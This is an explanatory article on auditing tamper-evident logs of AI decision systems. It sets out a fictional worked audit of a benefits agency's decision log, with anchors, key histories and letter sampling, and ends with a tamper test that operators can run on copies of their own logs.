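If the rules do not specify what a log must achieve, a log that the operator fully controls can pass. Stone presents AIVS as a format that satisfies Article 19 of the AI Act. Stone may be right, but only because the article requires companies to keep the logs without requiring the hashes to cover the amounts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* similarly rejects the view that logging under Article 12 is enough, because the article does not identify which records would settle a disputed claim or who must write them.

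A vague rule also gives the operator an advantage, because the operator interprets it when building the log, years before any dispute. A regulator or customer who reads "tamper-evident" more strictly learns of this interpretation too late to anchor the old records.

A rule can specify the result without naming a technology. In the paper's test of the claim that a firm's logs are "complete and tamper-proof", the auditor first checks the signatures and chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. The auditor then compares the logs with a record that the agent does not write, to find actions missing from the logs. For disputes with the operator, that second record should also come from a party the operator does not control.

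An operator could meet such a rule by emailing checkpoints to an outside party or using a timestamping authority, witnesses or a blockchain, and by keeping whatever second record suits its business. Legislators could limit the rule to decisions with serious consequences and require more frequent checkpoints where the risk is higher. An inspector could test compliance by asking the outside party for a checkpoint and comparing it with the log. Customers can require both the checkpoints and the second record without waiting for a law, by writing them into a contract before the operator records its first decision.

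## A worked audit of one log

Someone with the right to inspect a log still has to decide what to check, in what order, and what each result proves. The case below is fictional, but its method comes largely from guidance for financial and government auditors.

In 2025 a benefits agency used an AI system to decide one million applications, granting 800,000 and refusing 200,000. The recorder kept a signed hash chain. Every day at 18:00 the agency sent a signed checkpoint to an outside archive, which returned a signed receipt showing the time. A mailing company posted a letter for each decision.

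The system refused one applicant at 20:40 on 31 December. Her letter gave the reason as household income above the limit. On 8 January 2026 she complained that the income figure was wrong. The agency later sent her a log record that gave missing proof of address as the reason instead. She appealed, and in March the tribunal appointed an auditor.

The auditor does not know about three faults in the log:

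- On 12 January a manager changed the reason in the applicant's record, then recomputed and re-signed the rest of the chain.
- In May an administrator held back an anchor overnight while changing the software version recorded for 40 decisions. The agency blamed a network outage.
- In September the system refused 400 people during a trial of a stricter fraud rule. Those decisions never reached the recorder, so the log has only 999,600 records.

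### Fixing the claims and the period

The auditor starts by writing down exactly what the agency claims and which results would confirm or refute it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adapts this step from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. Before accepting an engagement under that standard, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

| Claim | Records and their writers | Decision rule |
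|---|---|---|
| The log still holds the applicant's record as the system wrote it on 31 December 2025 | Log (agency), anchors (archive), letters (mailing company) | Supported if an anchor from before her complaint covers the record and matches the log. Contradicted if an outside copy of the record differs. Otherwise undecidable. |
| The log has a record of every decision the system made in 2025, including trials | Log (agency), letters (mailing company), payments (the agency's bank) | Contradicted by one decision without a record. Supported only if outside records cover every decision and all of them match. |

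The agency and the auditor agree on these rules before anyone opens the log. Otherwise the agency could respond to a bad result by narrowing the claim, for instance by arguing that decisions made during a trial never counted.

### Getting keys, anchors and software from outsiders

*AS 1105*, an evidence standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. It also ranks evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. The standard covers financial audits, but the same reasoning applies to a log.

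The auditor therefore asks the archive for all its checkpoints and receipts, and for the public keys that the agency deposited there when it began using them. The auditor gets the letters from the mailing company and the list of payments from the bank.

The auditor writes the verification program from the log's published format. For CloudTrail, AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains how to rebuild the signed data, check the signature and compare each file's hash. If an operator does not publish its format, the auditor has to rely on the operator's own program.

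The agency offers its own folder of the archive's receipts. When a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, PCAOB requires the auditor to find out how the company received and kept it. The auditor must also either test the information for changes or test the company's controls over it. These requirements apply to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

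International standards may move in the same direction. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, summarises proposals that would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, using attributes such as accuracy, completeness and authenticity. The proposals would also remove wording about "accepting records and documents as genuine", though auditors would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. They are still drafts, and IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

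The auditor can easily check every receipt because each one carries the archive's signature. The archive's own list will also show whether any receipts are missing from the agency's folder.

### Recomputing the chain and matching every anchor

The program recomputes the hashes of all 999,600 records in about a minute. Every hash matches, the sequence numbers have no gaps, and the signature on the closing checkpoint is valid, so these checks detect none of the three faults.

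The auditor then compares each anchor's head and record count with the log. The schedule requires 365 anchors for the year, the archive has 365, and all of them match.

The receipts show that the anchor due at 18:00 on 14 May arrived at 09:30 the next morning, 15.5 hours late. The auditor finds such delays by comparing the archive's receipt times with the schedule and with the times of the records. CloudTrail's digests allow a similar check. AWS explains that when a digest is late, its oldest event is earlier than the start of the period the digest covers.

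The agency says a network outage delayed the anchor. Under the PCAOB's standard, asking a company's staff is not sufficient evidence by itself, so the auditor contacts the network provider, which confirms an outage from 17:40 to 21:10. The mailing company received that evening's letters at 21:15, which shows that the agency's connection was working again more than 12 hours before the anchor arrived.

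The auditor also checks every record in the late batch against its letter. The mailing company had all 2,740 letters by 21:15, so later changes to the log could not affect its copies. The outcome and reason match in every case. But the letters do not include the software version, so this comparison cannot reveal the administrator's 40 changes.

The last anchor of the year, made at 18:00 on 31 December, covers 998,915 records. The remaining 685 have no anchor. The next day's anchor would normally have covered them, but the agency started a new chain at midnight, so they remain exposed permanently. If the agency had copied the old chain's final hash into the new chain's first record, the 1 January anchor would have covered the whole old log.

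The applicant's record is one of the 685. The mailing company received her letter at 21:00 on 31 December, and its copy and hers both give the reason as income above the limit. So she did not forge the letter, and the log record differs from what the agency told her at the time.

### Checking the key history

The agency used one signing key until 30 June and has used another since 1 July. The auditor checks that each checkpoint was signed with the key in use when the archive received that checkpoint. The auditor also asks whether the agency has revoked either key or reported one stolen. The agency has done neither, and all 365 checkpoints pass.

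The closing checkpoint is dated 31 December, 23:59, and has a valid signature from the second key. No outsider received the checkpoint that night, and the key was still in use in January, so the checkpoint could have been signed on 31 December or backdated during a rewrite on 12 January.

The auditor looks for evidence that could distinguish between them. A list of requests to the signing service might have shown a second signature in January, but the agency kept none. A backup from 1 January would have contained the original record, but the agency deletes backups after 30 days. If the agency had printed each record's hash on the decision letter, the applicant's copy could have shown whether the record had changed.

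### Sampling letters back into the log

The auditor next looks for decisions missing from the log. The bank's list of payments is electronic and includes decision numbers, so a program can check all 800,000 grants. The PCAOB suggests testing every item when an auditor can automate the procedure effectively. The program finds a log record for every payment.

Refusals lead to letters but no payments. The mailing company stores the letters as page images and charges for each one it retrieves, so the auditor first looks for a cheaper test. *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a US Government Accountability Office guide for auditors who use data as evidence, includes a basic test that compares the number of records with the agency's own total. The agency's annual report gives 999,600 decisions, but the agency took that figure from the log. The mailing company billed for 1,003,100 letters, including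 an unknown number of reprints. Neither total shows whether records are missing.

The auditor therefore takes a random sample of letters and looks for each one's record in the log. As with the refunds, a sample drawn from the log could not reveal a missing record. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, an auditor can likewise look for a company's unrecorded sales by sampling its shipping documents.

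FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US food safety inspectorate, gives the formula for the size of such a sample. If a share v of the decisions is missing from the log, a random letter has a matching record with probability 1 − v. The chance that all n letters have records is (1 − v)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing record is

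p = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − v), rounded up.

| Share missing | Missing from one million | Letters needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 299 letters reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 7,488 | 11% |
| One record | 1 | 950,000 | 0.03% |

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the population. The last row instead uses the share of letters drawn, which is the chance that the sample includes one particular letter.

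A sample without omissions does not prove that the log is complete. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from a US accountants' guide, gives upper limits on the error rate for a given sample result. For 300 items, the limit is 1.0% if the auditor finds no errors and 1.6% if the auditor finds one.

The auditor has to choose the highest error rate to tolerate. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate errors in 5% of cases may accept a sample of 60 items if none has an error. At the benefits agency, tolerating 5% could mean that 50,000 people have no record of the decision in their case.

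PCAOB also notes that dividing items into similar groups can reduce the sample needed. All the missing decisions in this case are refusals, and the mailing company can list refusal letters separately. A sample of 2,995 letters has a 70% chance of including at least one of the 400 if it is drawn from all one million letters, and a more than 99% chance if it is drawn from the 200,000 refusal letters.

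The selection has to be random. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook from a US bank regulator, warns that examiners cannot draw conclusions about a whole population from items they chose by judgement. The applicant's disputed record, for example, does not show how many other records are wrong.

The auditor selects 2,995 refusal letters using random numbers that the agency did not choose. Six letters have no record in the log, and the mailing company cannot open the files for another two. The PCAOB says that an auditor testing a company's controls should ordinarily count items that cannot be examined as errors. The auditor therefore uses eight, not six, for a cautious estimate of the error rate. But the auditor cannot say that the agency failed to record those two refusals, which stay undecidable under the rules in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

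Six missing records in 2,995 suggest about 400 among all the refusals, although any number from about 170 to 790 is plausible. That is serious enough for the auditor to pay for all 200,000 letters. The company recovers the two damaged files from a backup, and both decisions are in the log. The auditor then compares the full set of letters with the log and finds exactly 400 letters without records. Each of the 199,600 refusals in the log has a letter, so there is no sign that the agency invented any.

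The mailing company posted all 400 unmatched letters between 8 and 12 September, and all of them cite the same fraud rule. Its transfer files list the AI system as the sender, a detail missing for the undecided e-mail in the earlier case. GAO advises auditors to consider whether anyone could have altered the source documents. Here, the agency can upload letters to the mailing company but cannot change or delete them.

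### What the auditor can report

The report should give each finding separately, because a single verdict on the log would hide the differences between its parts.

| Finding | Conclusion it supports | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| All 365 anchors match the log | Nobody has changed the first 998,915 records since the archive received the anchor covering them | Whether those records were true when the recorder wrote them |
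| The applicant's letter and log record give different reasons, and no anchor covers the record | The log cannot establish why the agency refused her | Whether someone changed the record or the recorder stored the wrong reason from the start |
| The anchor for 14 May was 15.5 hours late, and the outage explains about three of them | The agency had time to rewrite that batch, but its outcomes and reasons still agree with the letters | Why the agency waited, and whether anyone changed other fields |
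| The system sent 400 refusal letters that have no record | The log is incomplete, which contradicts the agency's claim | Whether the omission was deliberate, and whether other refusals produced neither a letter nor a record |

GAO lets auditors conclude that data are sufficiently reliable for the audit's purpose, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. Auditors can reach different conclusions about different parts of the same data. Here the anchored records are reliable enough to show what the log contained when each anchor arrived. The log is not reliable as a full list of refusals, and the reliability of the last 685 records is undetermined.

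The manager changed the applicant's record, but the auditor cannot prove it. The auditor should report the two conflicting reasons and the missing anchor without accusing anyone of forgery. The tribunal can still give more weight to the letter, because an outside company had a copy before the dispute began. The agency should also contact the other 400 people, who may need evidence for their own appeals.

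GAO asks auditors to describe the steps they took, any concerns about the data, and how reliable they judge it to be for the audit's purpose. A sentence such as "400 of 200,000 refusal letters have no matching record" is therefore more useful than "the log passed verification with exceptions".

### A tamper test for operators

An operator can find many of these weaknesses before a dispute by tampering with a copy of its own log. The test needs a separate system with its own signing keys, so that no forged checkpoint carries a genuine signature. It also needs test anchors that the people doing the tampering cannot change.

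| Change to the copy | Checks that should still pass | Expected alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one record in the middle | Hashes of all other records | The record's contents do not match its hash |
| Swap two records | Each record's own hash | The stored previous hash is wrong where the order changes |
| Delete the newest records, including some that an anchor covers | Hash chain | The log has fewer records than the latest anchor |
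| Edit a record, rebuild the whole chain and sign it with the current key | Hash chain and signature | The log does not match any anchor covering the edited record |
| Sign a new checkpoint with a retired key | Hash chain and the signature calculation | The key was not in use when the outside party received the checkpoint |
| Make 20 test decisions but withhold them from the recorder | Hash chain, signatures and anchors | Twenty outside records have no match in the log |

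The operator must withhold the test decisions before the recorder receives them, because deleting them after an anchor would test only the anchor comparison. The retired-key test also needs a second version, in which the forger backdates the checkpoint to when the key was valid. The verifier should then report that no outside receipt exists from that time.

Rewriting only the records added since the last anchor should produce no alarm. Repeating the test at different times of day shows how many records an insider could change unnoticed. An unaltered copy should also pass, since staff may start to ignore a verifier that often raises false alarms.

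An alarm should identify both the failed check and the affected records. AWS's validation command has separate messages for a changed log file, a missing file, an unknown public key and an invalid signature. The operator should also remove one of the test anchors, and the verifier should then warn that it could not complete the comparison, rather than report a pass or tampering.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a similar test for auditors, which has not been run. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields, records or the independent record, and re-sign a shortened log. They would count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false findings of a violation, and time each check. An operator can score its usual verification staff the same way by giving them a mix of altered and unaltered copies without saying which is which.

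The operator should repeat the withholding test whenever it adds a program that can make decisions. If the benefits agency had run the test before its September trial, it could have discovered that refusals under the new fraud rule never reached the recorder.
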